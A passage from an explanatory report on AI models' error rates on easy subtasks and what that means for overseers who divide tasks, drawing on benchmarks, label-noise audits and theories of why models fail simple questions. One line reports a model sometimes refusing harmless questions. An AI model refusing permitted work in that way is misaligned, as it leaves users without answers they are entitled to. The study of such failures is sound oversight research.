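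People might do badly by this standard too. A person who made random errors on 9.2 per cent of questions, the average for the final seeds, would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people repeatedly, so there is no human family score. The single-try error rate is more relevant for a single leaf, which a worker normally answers once. The family score is closer to what an overseer needs to know before handing over a batch of very similar leaves without checking any.

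### Scores of current models

The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8 per cent. The table shows these five and three others, each at its highest reasoning effort. The last four columns give family scores by type of task, in per cent.

| Model | Single try | Family score | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
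|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 55.8 | 51.5 |
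| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 52.2 | 9.2 | 21.3 |

Models ranked next to each other often differ by less than the margin of error, which is 4 to 8 points for most family scores and wider for single categories such as reasoning and language, which has only 18 families. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because it sometimes refused harmless questions or ran out of space before answering. These failures are visible, so they do less damage in a divided task than wrong answers, but wrong answers made up 95 per cent of all failed runs.

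Errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues had one AI model assign a cause to each failure and a second model repeat the work, and the two agreed in 84 per cent of cases. In 40 per cent of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An overseer who checks only whether an answer looks plausible will miss errors like these.

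Other visual tests have found much larger gaps between people and models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the faces or closed regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. Both models are older than those in the table. GPT-5.5's family score on Humanity's First Exam was 51.7 per cent, lower than the score of every model in the table except GPT-6 Luna.

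More reasoning helped a lot with text and very little with pictures. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its family score for maths and symbols fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its score for vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8. Across the 18 models, higher effort raised scores by an average of 28.5 points for following strict constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects. Some models gained little from higher effort, and Gemini 4 Neon did as well at low effort as at high. For most models in this test, however, giving the easy-looking parts of a divided task to a small model or a low effort setting to save money would have raised the error rate considerably.

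### Failures that repeat and failures that do not

Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from repeated errors, on prompts that a model failed in all six runs. The rest came from mostly random errors, on prompts that it failed in only some runs. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, however, the published scores imply that 11 prompts it failed every time account for about nine-tenths of its wrong answers, so asking it the same question again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

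When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four closely related prompts, it usually failed on only one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. Models that failed a prompt in every run therefore failed the related prompts less often than would be expected if they lacked the skill. If failures within a family were independent, the family score would be about the average pass^4 raised to the fourth power. For Gemini 4 Carbon that is 0.938⁴, or 77.4 per cent, close to its actual score of 80.5. For the other models in the top 12, the difference was between 1.9 and 7.8 points.

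However, different models tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. On the family's other three prompts, the models failed 11 of 324 runs. The researchers had checked that family by hand and found the logic consistent and the answer clear. Something about that prompt misled models from several companies, and it was not apparent from the type of task or the difficulty the writers intended.

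Both patterns make oversight harder. Suppose the official in charge of the air-filter report tests a model on three tables, finds no errors, and lets it read the other tables unchecked. The three successes are weaker evidence about the fourth table than they seem. A model from another company may also misread that table.

Earlier models could fail in the same way on text. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 almost never solved the puzzle with one pair of numbers and almost always solved it with another. Models did not have this trouble with control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total,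 so neither the addition nor the family relations were the obstacle.

### Small changes of wording

Humanity's First Exam both repeats questions and changes their details. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on such changes in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They took 541 instructions from IFEval, a standard test with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They generated nine "cousins" of each instruction. Three rephrased it, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three altered the requirement slightly, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. Their score, reliable@10, counts a case as passed only if the model satisfies all ten prompts, whereas pass^k repeats a single prompt.

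GPT-5, the most reliable of 46 models, met 95.9 per cent of the original instructions but passed only 78.4 per cent of the groups of ten in the extended test, IFEval++. Much of this drop is expected, because a model passes a group only if it succeeds on all ten prompts. A model that failed each prompt independently 4.1 per cent of the time would pass only 66 per cent of the groups, so GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain groups, more than those of the models in Humanity's First Exam. Rephrasing alone lowered the score less than the other changes did. GPT-5 satisfied an original and its three rephrasings in 90.4 per cent of cases, against 86.5 per cent when the variants added an extra requirement.

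Some of the failures may be caused by errors in the test. One model wrote the cousins and another checked them, and a single impossible instruction spoils a whole group. If 1 per cent of the cousins were faulty, about 9 per cent of the groups would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the checker caught more than 99 per cent of the faults that the researchers planted, but naturally occurring faults may be harder to spot.

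The same problem affects *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which ordinary questions from four public tests were paraphrased. Average accuracy usually fell by no more than about 5 points, but some models' answers to more than a fifth of the questions on a test changed between right and wrong when the wording changed. On school word problems, accuracy fell by a similar amount, 3 to 6 points, for nearly all of the 13 models, strong and weak alike, which is the pattern faulty paraphrases would produce. Human annotators judged that 92 to 98 per cent of the paraphrases had the same meaning as the originals, so faulty ones could explain a few points of the drop, although Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after stricter checks.

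### Easy for all four people

Four people attempted every seed, and Kelly and colleagues found that models did no better on the questions that people found easiest. Models correctly answered 89 per cent of the seeds that all four people solved and 93 per cent of those that only three solved. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 seeds that all four people solved.

This is the clearest support for the idea that human difficulty predicts little among tasks that are all easy, but it is weak because four people are too few to separate such similar questions. Suppose the seeds were equally hard and each person had an 87 per cent chance of solving any of them. Luck alone would then divide the 136 seeds that at least three of the four people solved into about 86 with four successes and 50 with three. The researchers found this same split, so the "easier" group may not have been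 easier.

The researchers also found that people were least accurate on maths and symbols, at 76 per cent, and most accurate on vision, at 84 per cent. Models scored 98 per cent on maths and symbols and 83 per cent on vision. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean that people and models ranked the skills in exactly opposite orders. Models almost always got logical deduction right, although it was the skill on which people did worst. They did badly on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest.

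The human accuracies cover all 315 original seeds, while the model accuracies cover the 136 that survived, only two of which test logical deduction. This mismatch does not fully explain the reversal, because the five models from the writing stage showed the same order of broad categories on all 315 seeds. The way the writers chose questions could also have produced part of it. To make a good model fail at logic, a writer may need a question with enough steps that people make mistakes too, whereas a simple picture of overlapping keys is enough for vision. The human accuracies would then partly reflect how difficult the writers had to make the questions in each category to find a failure.

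### Questions chosen because models failed them

Every seed had to produce at least one failure in 20 runs, four on each of five models. Assuming independent runs, a question that models miss one time in ten would pass that filter about 88 per cent of the time, but one they miss one time in a thousand would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. The benchmark therefore leaves out nearly all the elementary questions that models answer reliably, which may be the great majority. The last selection step also favoured questions that models fail, because in families without a flagged variant the researchers dropped the variant that models solved most often.

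The effect on the error rate could be large. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers in 2.2 per cent of its runs. If one in ten ordinary easy questions resembled those in the benchmark, and the model answered all the others correctly, its error rate on ordinary easy questions would be 0.2 per cent. Estimating that rate properly requires knowing how many candidate questions the five models answered perfectly.

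Selecting only questions that models failed can also hide a link between human and model difficulty. Suppose models fail 10 of 1,000 questions that are very easy for people and 100 of 1,000 that are slightly harder. In a benchmark made only of the failed questions, the two kinds would look equally hard because models would have failed all of them, even though the original failure rates differed tenfold.

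Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the selection, but point out that 16 of the 18 models appeared after they had finished collecting questions, so they did not pick questions against those models. That makes the scores a fairer comparison between models, but it does not make the questions typical, since newer models can share the weaknesses of older ones, and failures in this benchmark do concentrate on the same prompts. The smallest subtasks of a real divided task could also be harder than these questions in one respect, because nobody checks them for ambiguity first.

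Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes, to collect more tasks that leading models still get wrong. Such collections are useful for finding weaknesses, but they go out of date. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions that includes deliberate tricks, was also meant to show where ordinary people beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent, and its makers have since crossed out the claim that this beat every model tested.

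### Errors that were faults in the test

Estimating how often models fail ordinary easy questions requires questions that nobody chose because models fail them. Many older tests meet this condition, but they contain mistakes. When a model scores 95 per cent, the missing 5 per cent may be the model's errors or wrong answers in the key. To separate the two, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took questions from 15 well-known tests, gave them to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, including one that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. They called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a reliable model should score 100 per cent.

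Across the 14 text tests, models averaged a total of 216 errors before cleaning and 81 after, so roughly five-eighths of the apparent failures were due to faults in the tests. That share varied widely, as these six tests show. The last column gives the remaining errors divided by the number of questions left.

| Test | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to faults | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
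| One-step arithmetic (SingleOp) | 2.5 | 0.3 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% | 1.6% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% | 1.9% |
| High-school maths (MMLU) | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% | 7.3% |
| Claims about tables (TabFact) | 17.3 | 4.3 | 75% | 2.5% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% | 7.7% |

Across the four mathematics tests, the error rate falls steadily from high-school problems to single sums, where it is close to zero. OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes on the three simplest sets, which total 421 questions, so its error rate on such questions was below about 0.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Because these questions are ordinary ones, they provide better evidence about the error floor in simple arithmetic than Humanity's First Exam can.

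Failures on language questions were less predictable. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it got full of ink". Most of the models took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85 per cent of the time. In one example, the model answered wrongly even though its explanation gave the correct order. These questions are elementary for people, and the models made the errors repeatedly.

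Vendrow and colleagues reviewed only questions that at least one model had missed, so any faulty question remains if every model's answer matched the key. They may also have removed some sound questions, because a reviewer who has just seen a model misread a question may be quick to call it ambiguous. The models date from January 2025 or earlier. The tests were public, so some answers may have been in the training data.

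Label noise may also affect other results, such as the 3.8 per cent error rate that Yang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo on easy word problems, which may include faults in the problems themselves. In Humanity's First Exam, the audit removed 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy, or 46 per cent, so an unaudited version would have been very noisy. A later check by Claude Fable 5.2 found that only 3 per cent of the remaining answers marked wrong might be correct. This would change the averages little, but it matters more for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, because a faulty question counts against every model and GPT-6.2 Astra made few mistakes of its own. If the doubtful answers are spread evenly over the 18 models, they account for about an eighth of its errors. The 3 per cent figure is itself uncertain, because most of the doubtful answers concern pictures, which Claude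 Fable 5.2 misreads fairly often.

In the test closest to the filter report, a model has to decide whether a statement matches the data in a table. On the cleaned version of this test, models got 2.5 per cent of the questions wrong on average, which would mean seven or eight errors among the report's 300 evidence leaves. The best model, o1, made no errors in 173 questions, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or five wrong leaves in 300.

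## Why models fail tasks that people find easy

Dividing a task removes some causes of error but not others. Splitting a 200-row table into ten-row pieces should help a model that misreads the table because of its length, but it may not help a model that reports a plausible number instead of the one on the page. Researchers have proposed several causes for failures on easy tasks and have tested some much better than others.

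### Small errors that add up

A patient person can reverse a list of digits of any length. Models usually manage short lists, but their accuracy falls sharply on long ones. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, trace this to attention, which a model uses to weigh the earlier parts of a text when it chooses the next token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit). Each step of a reversal depends on only one digit, but they argue that the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, and that these small errors grow with the length of the list until the model picks a wrong digit.

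In their formula, the accumulated error has q independent parts. Each part follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to c, the length of the task. The model makes a mistake when the total size of the error crosses a fixed threshold. The probability of finishing without a single mistake is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter r measures how much noise each token adds, relative to the threshold. The parameter q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

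Accuracy is roughly 60 per cent when c is about 1/√r. For list reversal, the fitted values imply that this occurs at about 61 entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 66 for DeepSeek R1 and 141 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A simpler theory assumes that the model has the same small chance of error, p, at every token, so that accuracy is (1 − p)^c. This is the token-level version of the constant hazard that Ord proposed for longer tasks. Raju and Netrapalli report that this theory fits their data poorly. Their explanation is that errors at different tokens are not independent, because the model uses the same attention parameters throughout, so a slight error in representing an early digit affects every later step.

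The two theories differ most on short tasks. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table shows this case with r = 0.0001 and a constant rate chosen so that the two theories agree at 100 tokens.

| Length of task | Error rate with a threshold | Error rate with a constant chance per token |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00001% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 20.5% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
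| 200 | 77.9% | 60.0% |
| 400 | 93.9% | 84.0% |

For very long tasks, the upper limit of the integral, x = q/(2rc²), is close to zero. There e^(−t) is almost 1, so γ(s, x) is about x^s/s, and

a ≈ (q/(2rc²))^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1).

Accuracy therefore falls in proportion to c^(−q), and doubling the length divides it by about 2^q. In the table, where q is 2, accuracy drops from 22.1 to 6.1 per cent between 200 and 400 tokens, close to a quarter. (The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2q, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with −q.)

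Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on the three models, all with reasoning switched on. Besides list reversal, the tasks were repeated multiply-and-add steps, choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers. Accuracy collapsed as the tasks got longer, even though the prompts for several of them spelled out the method. The formula fit most of the accuracy curves well.

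The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where errors appeared and disappeared erratically as the numbers grew. The researchers suspected that the model was switching between methods, and the formula fitted when they told it which method to use. The formula also overestimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on short lists. This overestimate matters more for oversight than the good fits on long lists, because it suggests that some errors on short tasks have another cause. With only about 200 attempts at each length, the experiment could easily miss such errors in the other models.

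The evidence that attention causes the errors is also less direct than the fit makes it seem. A version that assumes errors from different tokens are unrelated, so that the width of the bell curve grows with the square root of the length, fits about as well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred their version because it gives more plausible values of q. In the multiply-and-add task, where at most 19 answers are plausible at each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fitted q was 13.9 under their version and 53 under the other.

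A better test made the relevant digits easier to pick out. In one multiplication prompt, the model first labelled every digit with its place in the number. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent at 16 digits with this prompt, compared with 7 digits with the ordinary one. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to that level at 11 digits with the ordinary prompt. The attention theory predicts Flash's improvement, although the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication.

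Length can also cause errors in less mechanical ways. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models which of four assignments of "true" and "false" made a logical formula true. OpenAI's o1 was right at least 98 per cent of the time when the formula had up to four levels of brackets, but at most 43 per cent of the time when it had up to twelve. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Accuracy fell partly because models stopped working through long formulas and looked for quick ways to eliminate options. DeepSeek R1's score on word problems also fell, from 65 to 25 per cent, when the researchers scattered 60 irrelevant sentences about four extra people through the text.

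### The pull of likely text

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, reasoned that this would pull models towards likely text even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one sentence could have produced a given coded message, so how common that sentence is should not affect how a model decodes it. But a model only estimates the probability that each sentence would produce the message. If the estimates are noisy, several sentences remain possible, and the model is biased towards the most common one.

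The researchers had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. The least likely answers were jumbled words, which people might also find harder to write down correctly. A second experiment avoided that problem by changing a single word in an ordinary sentence while keeping the grammar intact. In one case the correct answer said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

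GPT-4 also did better on common versions of the task, although a person who can decode one shift can decode the others. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 or 13, which are the usual ones online, and under 3 per cent with any other shift.

The same pull could affect the air-filter report. If nearly every study finds that filters reduce sick days and study 14 finds that they increase them, a worker summarising study 14 might write "reduce". The errors would then fall on the surprising findings, which an overseer most needs to hear about. But reading a result off a page is much easier than decoding a cipher, and the pull should be weaker where the model is surer of what the page says.

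These experiments used models that answered without reasoning first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of them with o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. But the effect of a task's rarity had largely disappeared. For instance, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for first letters. A difference reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

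*Strategy-Induct* (2026) later tested models on the ciphers using prompts that set out a strategy. The prompts helped most with the less common shifts, perhaps because they explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at low effort. Errors on rare tasks therefore seem easier to fix than errors caused by a preference for likely answers. A good instruction can make up for limited training on a task, but it is less clear what instruction would stop a model from preferring a likely answer.

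### Answering the familiar question

Models sometimes answer a well-known question that resembles the one they were asked. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second Friday to Monday, which leaves nothing to solve, and makes similar changes to 29 other riddles. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered versions. By contrast, a hundred people averaged 50.5 per cent on the originals and 80.5 per cent on the altered versions.

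In about 90 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models found a trick where there was none. The researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is good evidence that memory was one cause of the errors, because a riddle that was just confusing would have been hard in both versions.

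However, some of the altered questions are strange. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and many end with "How is this possible?", which suggests there is something to explain. People also missed about a fifth of the altered questions. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the results are weak evidence about models that do.

Malek and colleagues did include reasoning models. They changed a few characters in each of 97 famous puzzles to make the answer obvious, and every model did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. In one puzzle, there are chameleons of three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Starting with 13, 15 and 17, they can never all become the same colour, but with 15, 15 and 17 they can, because the two groups of 15 can pair off and turn into the third colour.

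| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

In 22 of the 97 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer that followed the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly.

The researchers rewrote 64 of the easy versions in a new setting, turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams, to check whether the models could handle the easy logic at all. All nine models tested did better, by 5 to 19 points. Resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore explains only some of the errors, since o3 still missed 20 per cent of the rewritten questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34 per cent. Marking may explain some of the remaining errors, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored only 72 per cent on the original puzzles in this smaller set, compared with 93.8 per cent on the full set.

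The familiar question that a model answers by mistake doesn't have to come from a famous puzzle. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias. The models respond to the stated distance by answering the everyday question of whether a short trip is worth driving.

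The surrounding text can determine whether the error occurs. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a version of the question correctly in all 100 runs when a short prompt gave it a structure for its reasoning. When the same structure was part of two longer prompts, like those companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Testing the question alone would not have predicted either result.

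Substitution may be a larger-scale form of the pull of likely text, in which the model produces a whole familiar solution rather than just a familiar word. The two need different precautions, though. An overseer can look for substitution by changing the setting of a question and comparing the answers, as Malek and colleagues did.

### Difficulties that models share

Language models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so tasks about letters could be hard for all models even though people find them easy. In Malek and colleagues' tests, all seven models scored at least 95 per cent when counting how often a given word appeared in a short paragraph. When they counted a given letter instead, o1 scored 100 per cent and the others scored at most 30 per cent. Tokens are only part of the explanation, because a paragraph contains many more letters than words, so counting letters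 is also a longer task. McCoy and colleagues also found that the models they tested could reliably spell their tokens.

Models sometimes use that knowledge only when they reason before answering. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a lot of it. GPT-5.4 got one question wrong in all 100 runs without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. So a model that repeats an error every time may still have the ability to answer correctly.

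*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared models with people on the New York Times puzzle Spelling Bee. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and players list words that use only those letters and include a particular one. Tuck and Verma tested 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 puzzles, and had results from 10,000 human players for each puzzle. The rank correlation between how often people missed a word and how often models missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model.

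Some short, common words were easy for people and very hard for models. About 91 per cent of players found "data", but 94 per cent of the model configurations missed it, and they missed "papa" and "toon" at similar rates. Weak models explain much of this, since 30 of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, and the best of those found only 23 per cent of all valid words. But the stronger models also seem to have had trouble with these words. The other nine configurations were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and the best GPT-5-mini configuration found 68 per cent of all valid words. Only about three of the 39 configurations found "toon", so at most about a third of these nine did.

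The comparison somewhat favours the people. Players could use hints, such as a list of the first two letters of the remaining words. "Data" was an answer in five of the 58 puzzles, so regular players may have learned to look for it. These words are also the most extreme cases from a list of about 2,000.

Tuck and Verma suggest that models neglect words with unusual letter patterns, which would be another form of the bias towards likely text, but they did not test this. They also found that models agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard, with an average correlation of 0.457, slightly higher than any model's agreement with people. This is weak evidence of a difficulty specific to models, because the agreement between models was measured on whole puzzles and the agreement with people on single words. Averaging over a puzzle removes noise, which tends to raise a correlation.

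In other areas, such as everyday reasoning, the same questions tend to be hard for people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared human accuracy on such questions with how strongly 42 open models leaned towards the right answer. Human accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher where a model leaned one standard deviation more strongly, after allowing for the type of question and how common the wording was. An overseer's sense of difficulty may therefore predict model errors better in everyday reasoning than in spelling.

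In the word puzzles, none of the 39 configurations listed a word containing a forbidden letter, but all of them left out many valid words. The models were much better at obeying the rule than at finding every word that satisfied it. This matters for a worker on the branch of the filter report about omissions, which requires finding everything that fits.

### What shorter pieces change

Dividing a task into shorter pieces helps most against accumulated errors. In the example with a threshold, reversing one list of 100 entries fails 37 per cent of the time, while reversing four lists of 25 almost never fails. If the chance of error per token were constant, the four short lists together would be as likely to contain an error as the long one. How finely to divide a task therefore depends partly on which theory is right. Short pieces, such as a single page, also give a worker less reason to take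 shortcuts.

A model's tendency to produce likely text does not depend on length in the same way. GPT-4 replaced one word in a single sentence, and a leaf that asks for only one number can also have an unlikely answer. The leaf's wording may matter more than its size. If a worker is asked whether the page gives the number of pupils as 412, the question already contains a likely answer, so it might be safer to ask how many pupils took part and compare the numbers afterwards.

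Substitution can occur even in a single-step task like the car-wash question, so dividing tasks more finely may not prevent it. Someone could divide that question by first asking what has to be at the car wash, but anyone who thought to ask that would already have noticed the trap. Removing surrounding instructions might help, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it could also remove the details that distinguish an unusual case from a familiar one.

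The difficulties that models share also occur in very small tasks, such as finding a four-letter word. So do the visual errors that made up most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, since a question about the mugs in one photograph is hard to divide. As tasks are divided into smaller pieces, these errors should make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

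## How subtask errors add up when a task is divided

If some errors do not become less likely as subtasks get smaller, dividing a task further eventually stops helping, because each added subtask is another chance for such an error. The following calculation illustrates this limit but is not a measurement of any model.

Suppose someone divides a task of size d, measured for example in pages or minutes of human work, into n equal parts, and the whole answer is right only if every part is. If errors are rare, the chance of a wrong answer is about the sum of the chances for the parts. Whether dividing the task makes a wrong answer less likely depends on how the chance of error varies with size.

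If the error rate is a constant f at every size, the undivided task fails with probability f and the divided one with probability nf, so cutting it into five makes failure five times as likely. If the error rate is f + kd, where k sets how fast error grows, each part has an error rate of f + kd/n and the total is nf + kd. The undivided task has an error rate of f + kd, so division never helps. Now suppose the error rate is f + kd², so that doubling the size quadruples the part of the error that depends on size. The total is then

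n(f + k(d/n)²) = nf + kd²/n.

Dividing the task into more parts raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at n = d√(k/f). Division no longer helps once n reaches kd²/f, the square of that best number. The table gives the total for d = 1 and k = 0.25.

| Number of parts | Total error if f is 1% | Total error if f is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 25% |
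| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 25 | 26% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 51% | 1.0% |

The simple sum overstates the larger figures. With an error floor of 1 per cent, dividing the task into five parts is best, and dividing it into 25 is no better than leaving it whole. With a floor of 0.01 per cent, the best number is 50. A floor a hundred times lower reduces the lowest possible total only tenfold, because that total, 2d√(kf), is proportional to the square root of the floor, f. The best size for a part is √(f/k), regardless of the size of the whole task. At that size, the floor accounts for half of each part's errors.

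Dividing a task can also introduce errors, because someone has to word each subquestion and fit its answer back in. If this goes wrong with probability c for each part, c adds to the floor f. With f at 0.01 per cent and c at 1 per cent, the totals are almost the same as in the middle column.

### How fast errors grow with size

Dividing a task therefore helps only if errors grow more than in proportion to its size. The threshold model of attention errors implies that they do, at least on short tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same in five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks repeated one operation N times, such as moving each letter of a string one place along the alphabet or adding two N-digit numbers. The study rejected a constant, independent chance of error per step for all 19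 accuracy curves. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent on short inputs and then dropped quickly, reaching 50 per cent at lengths between 7 and 344.

One of the formulas they tried instead, e^(−aN − bN²), is close to the quadratic case above when errors are small. Dividing the task shrinks only the bN² part, while the aN part stays the same however many pieces there are. This formula was never the best of the four they compared, but the differences were small, and the data don't show which formula is right. They also put ten problems in every prompt, so the collapse might come later if each problem were given alone.

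They then tested division on a task from quantum physics, in which the model multiplies two strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z position by position and keeps track of an overall factor of 1, −1, i or −i. If A(N) is the accuracy on an undivided task of length N, they expected an accuracy of

θ · A(N/n)^n

with n pieces, where θ is the chance of combining correct partial answers correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, θ was at least 99.5 per cent. The length at which it got half the answers right rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three, so the third piece added much less than the second. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash combined correct partial answers correctly only 82 per cent of the time with two pieces and 76 per cent with three. All of that loss came from the overall factor. When the researchers ignored the factor, Flash combined its answers perfectly and division helped it too.

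Giving each subtask its own prompt also avoids the loss of accuracy that can occur when questions share one. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several of them into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with ten graduate-level science questions per prompt, although the questions were unchanged and unrelated. Models reasoned less about each question when a prompt contained more of them. Typically, the reasoning per question shrank in proportion to m^(−0.54) for m questions, so each of ten questions got about 29 per cent of its usual amount. Accuracy fell most on questions that normally took long reasoning and held up on sets of questions that needed little, so subtasks that only involve finding a number on a page could probably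 share a prompt. The effect on a strong model can also be small. Opus 5 lost 0.9 percentage points with six questions per prompt when the questions were not selected for reliable answers.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* that pieces of intermediate size worked best for long documents. They cut inputs of 128,000 tokens into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, gave each piece to a separate copy of a 2024 model, and had another copy merge the results. On question answering and summarising, the best pieces for the three models compared were between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens long. The quadratic case predicts this, but so would many other rules, and for some models two quite different sizes did equally well.

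### What gets lost between the pieces

Dividing did not help with every document. In one task, Xu and colleagues masked a character's name in a script and asked who the character was. The clues were spread over the whole script, and dividing it gave poor results even where the model handled each piece well. Judging whether a dozen weak studies together support using air filters may be similarly hard to divide.

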